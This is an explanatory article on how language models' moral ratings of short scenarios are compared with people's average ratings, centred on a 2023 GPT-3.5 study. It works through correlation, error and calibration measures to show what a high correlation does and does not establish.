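# Language models as predictors of people's average moral ratings: how the match is measured and how far it can be trusted

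## What is compared when a model's moral ratings are checked against people's?

Moral psychologists get much of their evidence about how people tell right from wrong by showing participants a sentence about something a person did and asking how good or bad the act was. In recent years, researchers have given the same kind of sentence to language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and have compared the models' answers with the participants'. If the two agree closely enough, a model might save researchers some of the work of recruiting people. How closely they agree depends a good deal on what researchers compare.

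Most of the later debate goes back to *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a short article by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues in the July 2023 issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. It compared moral ratings of 464 short descriptions of acts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with people's average ratings, and reported a correlation of 0.95 (the maximum is 1).

### Scenarios, ratings and averages

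A scenario, or item, is a description of an act. *Impression formation stimuli* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2022) contains 160 of them, all beginning with "Person X". Some describe cruelty and some describe sacrifice. Many have little or no moral content, such as solving a crossword, because the researchers also wanted neutral items and items about competence. They recruited 400 people in the United States through the survey site Prolific. Each participant read 40 statements and rated each one on a scale from -4 (very morally bad) to +4 (very morally good). This is a graded rating, meaning a judgment given as a position on a scale rather than as simply right or wrong.

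Each statement received 100 ratings, and a model has to match their average, called the item mean. For example, the statement about kicking a pet dog hard in the head because it didn't come when called has an item mean of -3.31. No one gave it that exact rating, because the scale allowed only whole numbers.

Mickelberg and colleagues also published the standard deviation for each item, which measures how widely the ratings varied around the mean. It was 0.51 for sneezing loudly in an important meeting, which nearly everyone rated close to zero. It was 1.88, around a mean of -2.35, for taking $50 out of a found wallet and leaving the wallet on the floor, which some people rated much worse than others did. A study that uses only the means leaves out this difference in how much people agreed.

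An item's mean rating also depends on who the raters were, what they were asked and which scale they used. Two of the sources that Dillion and colleagues used contain almost the same scenario, about a soccer player who pretends that an opponent has seriously fouled him. The mean is -1.43 in one source and, after conversion to the same scale, -2.5 in the other. GPT-3.5 rated both versions -2.45, about one point from the first mean and 0.05 from the second. Ratings can also change with what the raters have recently read. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants, which found that people judge a misdeed less severely after seeing the identical description several times.

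### Why a scale and not a yes or no

An earlier study, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), collected only yes-or-no answers. It put 117 short questions, such as "Should I steal money?", to 29 students and then to 234 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The human score for each question was the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers, so it ranged from -1 if everyone said no to +1 if everyone said yes.

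Their model was BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. The researchers derived moral scores from its embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent sentences inside the model, rather than asking it for ratings. They computed embeddings for questions built on verbs such as steal, lie, love and help, then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the line along which these embeddings varied most. They called this line the model's "moral direction" and scored each new phrase by its position along it. These scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online participants' answers at 0.79. With verbs picked at random, the correlation was moderate at best and sometimes vanished.

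Averaging yes and no answers over many people gives a graded number, but that number measures how many people object to an act, which can differ from how strongly they object. Among the 29 students, stealing money and killing people both scored -1.0, the lowest possible score, because everyone had said no to both. Schramowski and colleagues remark that a single binary label cannot separate lying to somebody from physically harming them, and they presented their moral direction partly as a way to rank such acts. Dillion and colleagues make the same point about murder and lying, which most people would call immoral without thinking them equally bad. A graded rating lets each participant record the difference.

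The increase from 0.79 to 0.95 doesn't cleanly measure how much models improved, because the items, the participants and the form of the answer also changed. The model's ratings were also obtained differently. BERT's were computed from the geometry of its embeddings, while GPT-3.5 wrote its ratings as text.

### How the 2023 study worked

Dillion and colleagues took their scenarios from five published papers. Their posted data contain 150 scenarios from Effron, 144 from Mickelberg and colleagues, and 132 from a set of vignettes in which a bystander sees someone break one kind of moral rule, such as fairness or loyalty. Sixteen of those 132 are controls in which the person only breaks a convention, such as by drinking a whole cup of coffee with a stirring spoon. Of the rest, 20 are about people's conduct off duty and online, and 18 are about soldiers in war.

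The original studies did not all use the same scale, so Dillion and colleagues averaged the ratings for each scenario and converted the averages to a scale from -4 to +4. The conversion cannot recover judgments that the original scale did not let participants express. For example, people who rated the vignettes could not show that they found an act admirable, because their five options ran from not at all wrong to extremely wrong. The converted means for those items therefore range from 0 down to -3.8.

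For the model's ratings, the study used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that continued whatever text a user supplied. The text began with an instruction that the writer would rate each action below from -4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four actions followed, already rated.

- Pushing an amputee in front of a train had -3.78.
- Donating a kidney to a colleague had 3.51.
- Never having learned to ride a bicycle had -0.01.
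- Having memorised three of Shakespeare's plays had 0.28.

After these examples, the prompt gave the action to be tested and an empty slot for its rating, which the model filled in. This is a few-shot prompt, meaning that it includes worked examples but the model is not retrained on them. The examples show the format and where on the scale people put horrific, heroic and trivial acts.

The four example ratings are item means from Mickelberg and colleagues' participants. Although the instruction is in the first person ("I will rate"), a figure like -3.78 could only come from averaging many people's ratings. The prompt therefore steers the model towards a group average from the start, rather than towards the answer a particular person would give.

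It is unclear how many examples the model saw. In their article, Dillion and colleagues write that they conditioned GPT-3.5 on 16 of the Mickelberg scenarios before evaluating the remaining 464. The prompt they posted online has four examples, picked from those 16, and they mention about ten in the accompanying technical notes. They probably set 16 aside and used only some of them at a time. None of the 16 is among the 464 test items, so the discrepancy should not have inflated the result directly. But it makes the study harder to repeat, since the researchers warn in the same notes that the model's output is sensitive to details as small as a line break. They also checked for leakage, meaning that the model had seen the test scenarios or their ratings during training, and concluded that it had not memorised them.

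The 464 human means were compared with the 464 model ratings using the Pearson correlation, usually written r. Each scenario can be plotted as a dot on a chart, further right the better people thought the act and higher up the better the model rated it. If all the dots lie on a rising straight line, r is 1. If they form a shapeless cloud, r is near 0, and if they lie on a falling line, it is -1. An r of 0.95 means that the dots lie quite close to a rising line. That line need not be the one on which the two ratings are equal, so a model can have a high r even if its ratings are consistently too extreme.

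Some of the pairs behind the figure look like this.

| Act | Human mean | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a found wallet containing $1,000 | 3.55 | 3.99 |
| Sold their house to fund a local programme for the needy | 3.01 | 3.45 |
| Solved a crossword puzzle | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Stole into a parking place someone else was backing into | -1.94 | -2.45 |
| Yelled at a server because the meal was late | -2.35 | -3.45 |
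| Kicked a pet dog hard in the head | -3.31 | -3.99 |
| Threw a grenade into a bunker to flush out enemies | -0.21 | -3.45 |
| Coach celebrated with the opposing team after its win | -1.80 | 2.45 |

Dillion and colleagues also split the participants in the Mickelberg data by gender and by age group, and found that the model's ratings correlated above 0.93 with each group's averages. This check covers one of the five sources, whose participants were a convenience sample with an average age of about 34. If men and women in a sample mostly agree, a model that matches one group's averages will almost inevitably match the other's, so the result is weak evidence that the model would match groups that disagree more.

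GPT-3.5 also did better than Delphi, then a leading model for moral judgment, whose makers had trained it specifically on moral judgments collected from the public. The result attracted attention in good part because GPT-3.5 was a general-purpose model given a handful of examples.

### The misses and the authors' own doubts

The last two rows of the table are among the failures that Dillion and colleagues themselves point out. People condemned coaches who rooted for the other side, but GPT-3.5 did not. In the posted data, the model's rating of the celebrating coach is positive, while the human mean is negative and more than four points lower on an eight-point scale. The model gave the same 2.45 to a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team, while people gave her -1.5. The researchers suggest that language models may have trouble with the conflict between loyalty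 to one's team and good sportsmanship.

The other problem area they name is war, where GPT-3.5 rated killing enemies more harshly than people did. They again suspect a conflict between two considerations, since causing direct harm may also protect one's comrades and country. In the starkest case in the data, a soldier intentionally wounds a fleeing enemy he could have killed. People gave this a mildly positive 1.03, presumably because they compared it with killing him, while the model gave it -2.45.

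Both kinds of miss fit an explanation that the researchers offer for the model's success. Moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend so much on a few features that a sentence states outright: whether someone acted on purpose, whether damage followed and whether the victim was vulnerable. Most of the 464 items have one obvious reading on those terms, such as the wheelchair user who has a door shut in his face and the flood victims who receive food and clothing. Relying on those features fails when two intuitions compete. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and a few memorable misses picked out afterwards can't show whether it is right. The model also got several loyalty items right. For a mayor who calls the neighbouring town a much better town, people averaged -1.6 and the model gave -1.45.

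Dillion and colleagues call their finding "just one anecdote" and take no strong position on how far language models make human-like judgments in general. They expect the models to be most accurate for Western English speakers, and they recommend using them to supplement human participants, for instance to try out questions before a study.

### Predicting an average, simulating people, judging well

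A correlation between a model's ratings and people's mean rating of each item directly supports only the claim that the model can roughly predict a particular group's average rating of an act from a short description. Readers easily infer that the model also simulates people or judges well, but the correlation doesn't directly support either claim.

The original article, by Dillion and colleagues (2023), has a central box headed "GPT makes human-like moral judgments", but its main text is far more cautious. Critics have sometimes responded to the heading rather than the main text. For example, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes Dillion and colleagues as having claimed that language models can simulate human psychology. That goes well beyond what the main text claims, though the heading makes the reading understandable.

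To simulate people, a model would have to reproduce their disagreement as well as their average ratings. A simulated participant is a language model that takes the place of a human respondent in a study. In the usual method, as Schröder and colleagues describe it, the prompt describes the sort of person to imitate, then presents the scenario and the questionnaire. A hundred such participants should disagree with each other about as much as a hundred people do. A program that always returned the true item mean would have a correlation of 1 with the human averages, but its answers would contain no disagreement, so it would be useless for studying why one person minds the pocketed $50 and the next hardly does.

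Real models behave too much like that program. Schröder and colleagues collected new ratings of 30 of the scenarios from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model. For the scenario in which a man blocks his wife from leaving home or interacting with others, the human ratings had a mean of -3 and a standard deviation of 1.65, while the model's had a mean of -3.98 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Other studies they review found too little variety even when the prompts assigned the model different personas. Dillion and colleagues likewise write that any one language model can act as only a single participant, because training on many people tends to collapse their judgments into one typical opinion.

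A model that correctly reproduced every individual's answers would also get the averages right. Predicting the averages well is therefore weak evidence that a model simulates individuals, since there are much simpler ways to get an average right.

Judging well is also different from predicting the average rating, because the average person may be mistaken. In the coach example, the model's rating of 2.45 for celebrating with the winners is the worst kind of error when measured against the human mean. Yet it is defensible as a moral judgment, and many people who value sportsmanship would agree with it on reflection. Scoring a model by its distance from the average neither rewards it for being right when most raters are wrong nor penalizes it for sharing their prejudices.

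*Discerning What Matters* (2025), a paper on testing the moral competence of language models, compares predicting people's moral judgments to predicting their answers to maths questions. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would not thereby be good at maths, since it would have to reproduce people's common mistakes. The analogy is imperfect because maths answers can be checked independently of what anyone thinks, and philosophers disagree about whether moral answers can. But the argument only requires that a majority can be wrong about a moral question, which most people accept about the past, if not about the present. Schramowski and colleagues had already written in the BERT work that such models do not show what is actually right or wrong and that nobody should use them for actual advice.

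Showing that a model has good moral judgment would take different evidence from a match with people's average ratings. One candidate is people's approval of the model's reasoning. As Schröder and colleagues recount, Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of a representative American sample and of an expert ethicist. But approval is still people's opinion, and persuasive writing can win it. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) describes a more demanding standard in its account of a *Nature* paper by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. The researchers argue that present tests don't prove moral competence, and that a test should show how and why a model arrives at its response to a scenario. They are concerned about uses such as allocating organs for transplant, where someone would rely on the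 model in cases that people had not been asked to rate beforehand.

### After GPT-3.5

The 2023 result can't simply be rerun on the same model, text-davinci-003, because OpenAI gave developers until 4 January 2024 to replace it. Some later researchers measured the distance between a model's ratings and people's in scale points, as Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes. Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in the scenarios to see whether the model's ratings would move when people's did. Others have studied more than the judgments themselves. For example, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) also examines the motives that models attribute to the person who acted.

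## How is the correlation computed, and what does it leave out?

Eight of the 464 scenarios are enough to show how the correlation is computed. The ratings below come from the table that Dillion and colleagues posted online. The eight are not a fair sample, since they include two scenarios on which GPT-3.5 was about two points off.

| Act | Human mean | GPT-3.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicked a pet dog hard in the head | -3.31 | -3.99 | -0.68 |
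| Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour | -2.08 | -2.45 | -0.37 |
| Regularly stole office supplies | -2.01 | -3.45 | -1.44 |
| Forgot the bath water and flooded the house | -0.41 | -2.45 | -2.04 |
| Ordered a favourite dish | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Won an award at a karaoke event | 0.45 | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| Helped a neighbour move a piano | 2.35 | 2.45 | 0.10 |
| Saved a man from an oncoming car | 3.38 | 3.99 | 0.61 |

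Pearson's r depends on how far each rating lies from the average of its own list. For each scenario, subtract the overall human average from the human mean, subtract the model's overall average from the model's rating, and multiply the two differences. The product is positive if both ratings are above their averages or both are below. Adding up the products and dividing by a number that keeps the result between -1 and 1 gives r:

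r = Σ(h − H)(m − M) / √[Σ(h − H)² × Σ(m − M)²]

Here h is a scenario's mean human rating, m is the model's rating of it, H and M are the averages of h and m over all the scenarios, and Σ means "add up over all the scenarios".

For the eight acts, the average human rating (H) is -0.18 and the model's average (M) is -0.38. The rating for kicking the dog is about 3.1 points below the average for people and 3.6 below for the model, so the product of the two differences is about 11.3. The products for all eight acts add up to 46.16. The squared differences from the average add up to 36.44 for people and 66.83 for the model. Multiplying those two sums and taking the square root gives 49.35. The correlation is 46.16 divided by 49.35, or 0.94.

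A large error can lower r only slightly. The model's worst error of the eight is on the flooded bath, but both ratings of it are below their averages, so the product of their deviations is still positive. The error lowers r only by making the denominator larger.

### Why shifting and stretching don't matter

Replacing every model rating m with a + bm, where b is a positive number, does not change r. Adding a moves every rating and the average by the same amount, so the differences from the average stay the same. Multiplying by b makes each difference b times as large, which multiplies both the top and the bottom of the formula by b, so the b cancels.

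If each of GPT-3.5's eight ratings were halved and then raised by 2, kicking the dog would get 0.005, stealing office supplies 0.28 and saving the man almost 4. Nothing would be rated as wrong, but the correlation with people's ratings would still be 0.94.

Checking whether a model uses the scale as people do therefore requires other measures, and four common ones are useful alongside r.

**Spearman's rank correlation** uses only the order of the ratings and ignores the distances between them. It replaces each rating with its rank, gives tied ratings the average of the ranks they share, and computes Pearson's r on the ranks. If there are no ties, the formula simplifies to 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a scenario's two ranks and n is the number of scenarios. For the eight acts, the coefficient is 0.95 rather than 1 because the model rated stealing office supplies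 below closing the lift door, while people rated them very slightly the other way round, and because it tied two pairs of acts that people separated. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, a 2026 paper on how models' moral choices change with context, uses Spearman's coefficient for comparisons across 20 scenarios because a few outliers can distort Pearson's r in such a small set.

**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the gap between the model's ratings and people's, Σ|m − h| / n. For the eight acts it is 0.93 scale points, and the bath and the karaoke award account for more than half of that. Mean absolute error doesn't show the direction of the errors. Keeping the plus and minus signs gives an average of only -0.20, because the model was too harsh on some acts and too generous on others.

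**The regression slope** shows whether the model stretches the scale. It is Σ(h − H)(m − M) / Σ(h − H)², the average number of points the model's rating rises when the human mean rises by one. For the eight acts it is 1.27, so the model exaggerates the differences between them. Predicting the human means from the model's ratings instead gives a slope of 0.69, rather than 1/1.27 ≈ 0.79, because the dots do not lie exactly on a line.

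**The concordance coefficient**, which the statistician Lawrence Lin devised, combines these concerns in one number:

concordance = 2Σ(h − H)(m − M) / [Σ(h − H)² + Σ(m − M)² + n(H − M)²]

The coefficient reaches 1 only if every model rating equals the human mean for the same act. A difference between the model's average rating and the human average lowers it by increasing the last term in the denominator. A difference in spread lowers it because the first two terms in the denominator then add up to more than the largest possible numerator. For the eight acts, the coefficient is 0.89.

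The table compares GPT-3.5's real ratings with the altered ones that never condemn anything.

| Measure | Real ratings | Halved, plus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.93 | 1.99 |
| Regression slope | 1.27 | 0.63 |
| Concordance coefficient | 0.89 | 0.54 |

A chart can hide the same faults if its maker standardises the ratings first. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) compares how strongly language models praise or criticise users' stated intentions with the human scores that Schramowski and colleagues collected for their BERT study. The rank correlations run from 0.65 for Meta's Llama 3 to 0.81 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The paper's charts rescale both sets of scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and a diagonal line marks perfect alignment. Some rescaling was unavoidable, since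 strength of praise and the balance of yes and no answers have no common unit. But once both sets have the same average and spread, the slope of the fitted line equals r, and a model that praises or criticises excessively would look the same as a more moderate one.

### How the choice of scenarios affects r

The correlation depends on the scenarios as well as the model. If the scenarios are all either very good or very bad acts, a model can reach an r close to 1 just by telling them apart.

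Schröder and colleagues gave 30 unaltered scenarios to people and to GPT-4o-mini, and the two sets of average ratings correlate at 0.99. But none of the human averages falls in the middle of the scale, between -1.96 and 2.4. A program that gave 4 to each of the 16 good acts and -4 to each of the 14 bad ones would also correlate with the human averages at 0.99. The correlation is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o-mini can tell a very good act from a fairly good one.

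Within the published table, r is 0.56 among the bad acts and -0.09 among the good ones, so the model's ratings of good acts had essentially no linear relation to people's. Both figures are rough because there are so few scenarios. They are also weak evidence about GPT-4o-mini's general competence, since Schröder and colleagues chose the items to study rewording and had no reason to fill the middle of the scale. The 464 scenarios are a harder test in this respect because they include dozens of neutral acts, such as ordering a favourite dish.

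The fall in r within each half is an example of range restriction. A correlation compares the variation that two sets of ratings share with all the variation they have. If the scenarios cover a narrow part of the scale, there is less variation to share, while errors of the same size remain. For a straight-line relation whose errors are equally large everywhere, the correlation in the narrower set is

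r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the full set and u is the spread of human means in the narrower set divided by their spread in the full one. If u is one fifth, an r of 0.95 drops to 0.52 without the model's errors getting any larger.

Four groups of scenarios in the data from Dillion and colleagues show the effect of this. Three come from Clifford and colleagues' 2015 vignettes about bystanders, and the fourth consists of the scenarios about soldiers.

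| Scenarios | Number | r | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in war | 18 | 0.95 | 1.82 |
| Disloyalty | 16 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Disobedience and disrespect for authority | 17 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Breaches of convention | 16 | -0.18 | 0.23 |

In these four groups, the correlation is highest where the model's ratings were furthest from people's and lowest where they were closest. This isn't a general rule, and other groups would not fit the pattern so closely, but it shows that r can badly mislead someone who wants to know which topics a model handles well.

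GPT-3.5 rated the soldiers' acts more harshly than people did, but this barely affects r. The model's average rating was -1.21, and the human average was almost exactly zero. For these scenarios r is 0.95, the same as for the whole set, because the acts range from rescuing a child to executing prisoners and the model put them in roughly the same order as people did.

The correlation can be low even when the model's ratings are close to people's, as they are for the breaches of convention. People gave all 16 of these acts, such as eating ice cream with a fork, a mean rating between -0.5 and 0, and the model's ratings lay between -0.45 and 0.14. The model correctly rated the acts as morally trivial, which is the main thing to get right about them. But r measures whether it also reproduced differences of a tenth of a point between these acts. It didn't, and some of those differences are probably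 due to chance.

Combining the 16 breaches of convention with the 17 scenarios about authority gives an r of 0.94, although neither group alone had an r above 0.41. Nearly all of the increase comes from the large gap between the two groups' ratings, which the model reproduced.

The disloyalty scenarios have both a restricted range and real model errors. The human means run only from -2.8 to -1.4, and their spread is about a fifth of the spread in the full set. The model gave positive ratings to four of the 16 scenarios, all of which people rated negatively. Two of the four are the celebrating coach and the coach's wife with her bake sale. The other two, which the model rated less positively, are a swimmer who cheers as a foreign rival beats his teammate and a class president who calls a rival college the better school.

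The model approved of four acts that people condemned. Leaving these out reduces the mean absolute error from 0.99 to 0.30 but raises Pearson's r only from 0.61 to 0.69. People condemned the four acts comparatively mildly, at -1.8 to -1.4, so the acts the model rated highest were also near the top of the human order. Pearson's r partly reflects that similarity in order, even though the ratings have opposite signs.

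A low correlation within one topic therefore may not mean that the model predicts that topic poorly. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* also splits its actions into categories and finds that the correlations vary more within categories than for all actions together. The paper suggests that some models may be less well aligned with people on particular subjects. That may be right, but smaller groups of actions with a narrower range of ratings would produce more varied correlations even if the models were equally good at every subject.

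Wide-ranging sets have the opposite problem, because almost every model does well on them and an r of 0.97 no longer distinguishes a strong model from a weak one. In *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026), people and models rated 68 sentences from -10 (very morally wrong) to 10 (very morally virtuous). The acts ranged from selling fake cancer medicine to donating a kidney to a stranger. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, correlated with the human means at 0.97, and Gemma 3 27B, with almost four times as many parameters, reached 0.98. The sentences also describe only 17 acts, each written in four versions with different numbers of grammatical mistakes, so the test is less varied than a set of 68 separate acts would be.

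### Ratings that are too extreme

The most direct test of whether large gaps can remain despite a high r is a study in *Scientific Reports* led by the communication researcher Matthew Grizzard. According to Ohio State University, 940 people evaluated 60 moral, immoral and neutral behaviours. The team compared their average ratings with the predictions of two OpenAI models: text-davinci-003, also used in the 2023 study, and the later GPT-4o.

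The predictions correlated highly with the human averages, but differed clearly from them on 52 of the 60 behaviours. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

The size of the gaps matters more than their number, because a mean of hundreds of human ratings is precise enough to make even small gaps statistically significant. If all 940 people rated a behaviour and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.06 points, so a gap of 0.2 points would be significant. Many gaps of that size would matter little to someone sorting acts into roughly good and roughly bad, but they would be a problem for someone who wants to know whether people find one act half a point worse than another.

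In the table from Schröder and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's average rating was more extreme than the human mean on 29 of the 30 original items. Those ratings give a mean absolute error of 0.89 points on the scale from -4 to 4, and a regression slope of 1.29, close to the 1.27 for GPT-3.5 on the eight acts. For example, people gave -1.96 to whipping a pony for breaking out of its pen, and the model gave it -3.58. For copying a classmate's answers in an exam, the figures were -2.24 and -3.8.

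Part of the reason may be that an average over many people rarely gets close to the end of a scale. Even for an appalling act, some participants choose -3, and a few misread the question or click carelessly. A model that answers like one very consistent rater could simply give -4. Its ratings would then be too extreme as predictions of an average, even though they wouldn't be strange as one person's answers.

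In the data from Dillion and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rated some morally neutral acts differently from people. It gave 2.45 both to winning a weightlifting contest, which people rated 0.41, and to helping a neighbour move a piano. It gave -1.45 to arriving at the airport without a passport, which people rated 0.06. The model seems to have treated good luck and skill as slightly virtuous and mishaps as slightly wicked, whereas people mostly didn't, at least when the scale asked about morality.

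Later models show a similar tendency on other kinds of moral question. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares human and model ratings of a person in a short scenario, with versions about a butcher, a construction worker and a firefighter. In all three versions, Claude and GPT-4o rated the person as more immoral than human participants did, and Claude's ratings were harsher than GPT-4o's.

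When a question offers a choice instead of a scale, a model can put too much probability on one option, much as it can give ratings that are too extreme on a scale. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares the probability that a model gives to each option with the share of people who chose it. Besides mean absolute error, it uses cross-entropy, which is −Σp log q, where p is the share of people who chose an option and q is the model's probability for it. Cross-entropy heavily penalises a model for giving a very low probability to an option that many people chose. Suppose 60% of people choose one of two options. A model that gives that option a probability of 60% has a cross-entropy of 0.67 (using natural logarithms), while a model that gives it 99% has 1.85, even though both give the higher probability to the option that most people chose.

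Models in the Claude 4.5 and GPT series agreed well with people on the basic scenarios but had high cross-entropy. The paper also scores how much of the answering falls near an even split. People scored 0.6, while those models scored 0.2 or less. Two other models scored about as high as people did, but the paper attributes this to randomness in their answers rather than recognition of which dilemmas are hard. A model can therefore match people's overall score without being split on the same scenarios.

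### Ratings that clump together

Grizzard's team found another fault that barely affects r. Across the 60 behaviours, one model used only nine different ratings and the other only 16, while the human averages had 57 different values, according to Ohio State University. The models therefore gave identical ratings to acts that people judged quite differently.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a person who must choose a whole number from -4 to 4 also has only nine options. The human averages take so many values because averaging hundreds of whole numbers produces decimals. But a researcher who wants to use a model's rating in place of the average needs those finer distinctions, and a model can't supply them with single answers that clump around a few values.

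The same pattern appears in the 2023 data. GPT-3.5 used only 21 different values for 464 scenarios, and more than a quarter of its ratings are exactly -2.45. It gave that rating to having an affair with a best friend's wife, which people rated -3.4, to forgetting a wedding anniversary (-0.76), and even to wounding a fleeing enemy (1.03). Most of its other ratings also end in .45 or .99. It looks as if the model used a few stock numbers for "bad", "very bad" and so on, and wrote two decimals because the examples in the prompt had them.

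Later models differ in how much their estimates cluster at a few values. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied appropriateness, which is close to morality but not the same. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus. About 40 Americans rated each scenario from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and the researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating. GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave finely graded estimates, while Claude Sonnet 4's clustered at 1.25, 2.35, 3.25, 4.25, 6.75, 7.85 and 8.75.

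Strimling and colleagues also rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to whole numbers, which left at most ten different values. The squared correlation (R²) fell only from 0.89 to 0.88, while the mean absolute error rose from 0.68 to 0.75, a noticeable but modest increase. Clumping therefore lowers the correlation little if each rating is close to the right value. GPT-3.5's -2.45 is a problem because the model gave that rating to acts that people placed several points apart.

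Their comparison of models shows that correlation and average error can rank models differently. GPT-5 had the highest R², 0.91, which corresponds to an r of about 0.95, but its mean absolute error was 0.81. The older GPT-4.5 had a slightly lower R² of 0.89 and a smaller error of 0.68. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was in between, at 0.76. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on both measures, with an R² of 0.82 and an error of 0.87. The researchers conclude that knowing how scenarios compare with each other and knowing where they belong on the scale are separate abilities, and that the second need not improve when the first does. One pair of models is thin evidence for a trend, but someone who chose by correlation would have picked GPT-5 even though GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings more accurately.

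These errors are smaller relative to the scale than GPT-4o-mini's. An error of 0.81 is 9% of a nine-point span, while GPT-4o-mini's 0.89 is 11% of an eight-point span. The prompts may partly explain the difference. Strimling and colleagues asked the models to estimate American respondents' average rating, whereas Schröder and colleagues gave the model the participants' instructions and some rated examples. Because the models and scenarios also differed, we can't tell from this comparison whether asking for an average makes ratings less extreme.

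The gap between pattern and distance is even wider in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025), which covers how 75 models prioritize broad values rather than how they judge acts. It scores separately how well a model matches the pattern of human priorities and how close it comes to them, with higher scores better on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.98 for pattern and 0.31 for distance, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.96 and 0.32. Individual people don't match the average profile perfectly either, and both models were near the middle of the human range overall. Still, someone who saw only the pattern scores would think the match was almost complete.

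### What recalibration can repair

Ratings that are consistently too extreme are easy to correct if some human ratings are available. A researcher can fit a straight line that predicts the mean human ratings from the model's ratings, then use the line's predictions in place of the raw ratings. For GPT-3.5's ratings of the eight acts, the line is 0.08 + 0.69m, where m is the model's rating. This correction changes the rating for kicking the dog from -3.99 to -2.67 and reduces the mean absolute error from 0.93 to 0.65. The reduced error is an optimistic estimate because the line is tested on the same eight acts used to fit it.

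The average squared error splits into three parts, which show how much a line can achieve:

average of (m − h)² = (M − H)² + (s − rt)² + (1 − r²)t²

Here s is the standard deviation of the model's ratings and t is that of the human means. The first part of the error comes from a shift of all the model's ratings up or down, and the second from stretching or squeezing them. A straight line can remove both, but not the third part, which comes from the scatter of the dots around the line. For the eight acts, the shift accounts for 3% of the squared error, the stretch for 57% and the scatter for 40%.

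The correlation r is a useful measure of how well a model would predict the human means after the best linear correction. Even when r is 0.95, the typical remaining error is 31% of the standard deviation of the human means, because the square root of 1 − 0.95² is 0.31. That standard deviation is about 2.2 points in the 464 scenarios, so the remaining error is roughly 0.7 points.

Recalibrating GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the 30 items from Schröder and colleagues reduces the mean absolute error from 0.89 to 0.33. A much cruder method does just as well: predicting the human average for each group, 2.99 for every good act and -2.75 for every bad one, gives an error of 0.31. After recalibration, the model's ratings of these items were therefore no more useful than a list of which acts are good and which are bad.

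Recalibration does not remove clumping, because any formula that takes only the model's rating as input, whether a line or a curve, corrects equal ratings by the same amount. For example, GPT-3.5 rated both closing the lift door and flooding the bath at -2.45. The recalibration line changes both ratings to -1.61, but people's average ratings were -2.08 and -0.41, respectively.

Errors specific to one topic also remain after correction. GPT-3.5 gave -3.99 both to a politician who spends tax money on his own house and to a soldier who cuts off a village elder's beard to shame him. People rated the first -3.8 and the second -1.48. A separate correction for war scenarios could bring the soldiers' ratings closer to people's, but fitting it would require human ratings of war scenarios, and the researcher would have to know in advance that the topic needed one. The error on the coach who celebrates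 with the other team is even harder to correct, because the model rated most of the other disloyalty scenarios about right.

### What repeated sampling can repair

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different ratings. Averaging repeated answers reduces this random error, and ten independent answers cut its variance to a tenth. Averaging does not reduce errors the model makes every time.

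GPT-4o-mini's answers varied little when the same question was repeated. Schröder and colleagues asked it about each item ten times, and on 29 of the 30 original items the standard deviation of its answers was 0.26 or less. For those items, the standard error of a ten-answer average is at most 0.08 points. The average gap between its ratings and people's was much larger, at 0.89 points, so even a thousand repetitions would have left it almost unchanged.

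The one exception was giving one's coat to someone when it was cold, for which the model's ten answers averaged 3.04, with a standard deviation of 2.47. Nine answers near 3.8 and one near -4 would produce these figures, so the model probably rated this act as highly immoral once. That answer apparently brought the average close to the human mean of 3.09, and this is also the only item on which the model's average was not more extreme than people's. The median would have been about 3.8, in line with the model's other ratings of good acts.

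Repeating the same prompt also doesn't help if the model always picks its most probable answer, as it did in Cho and colleagues' study. They varied the prompt instead, asking 100 times with a different random selection of ten sentences each time. Averaging over such prompts can remove the effect of which sentences happen to appear together.

Averaging several answers to the same scenario can smooth out clumped ratings only if the answers differ, so that their average can fall between them. Strimling and colleagues averaged five answers for each scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4's estimates still clustered around the same few values. They had set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to a fairly low 0.25. A higher setting might have spread the estimates out more.

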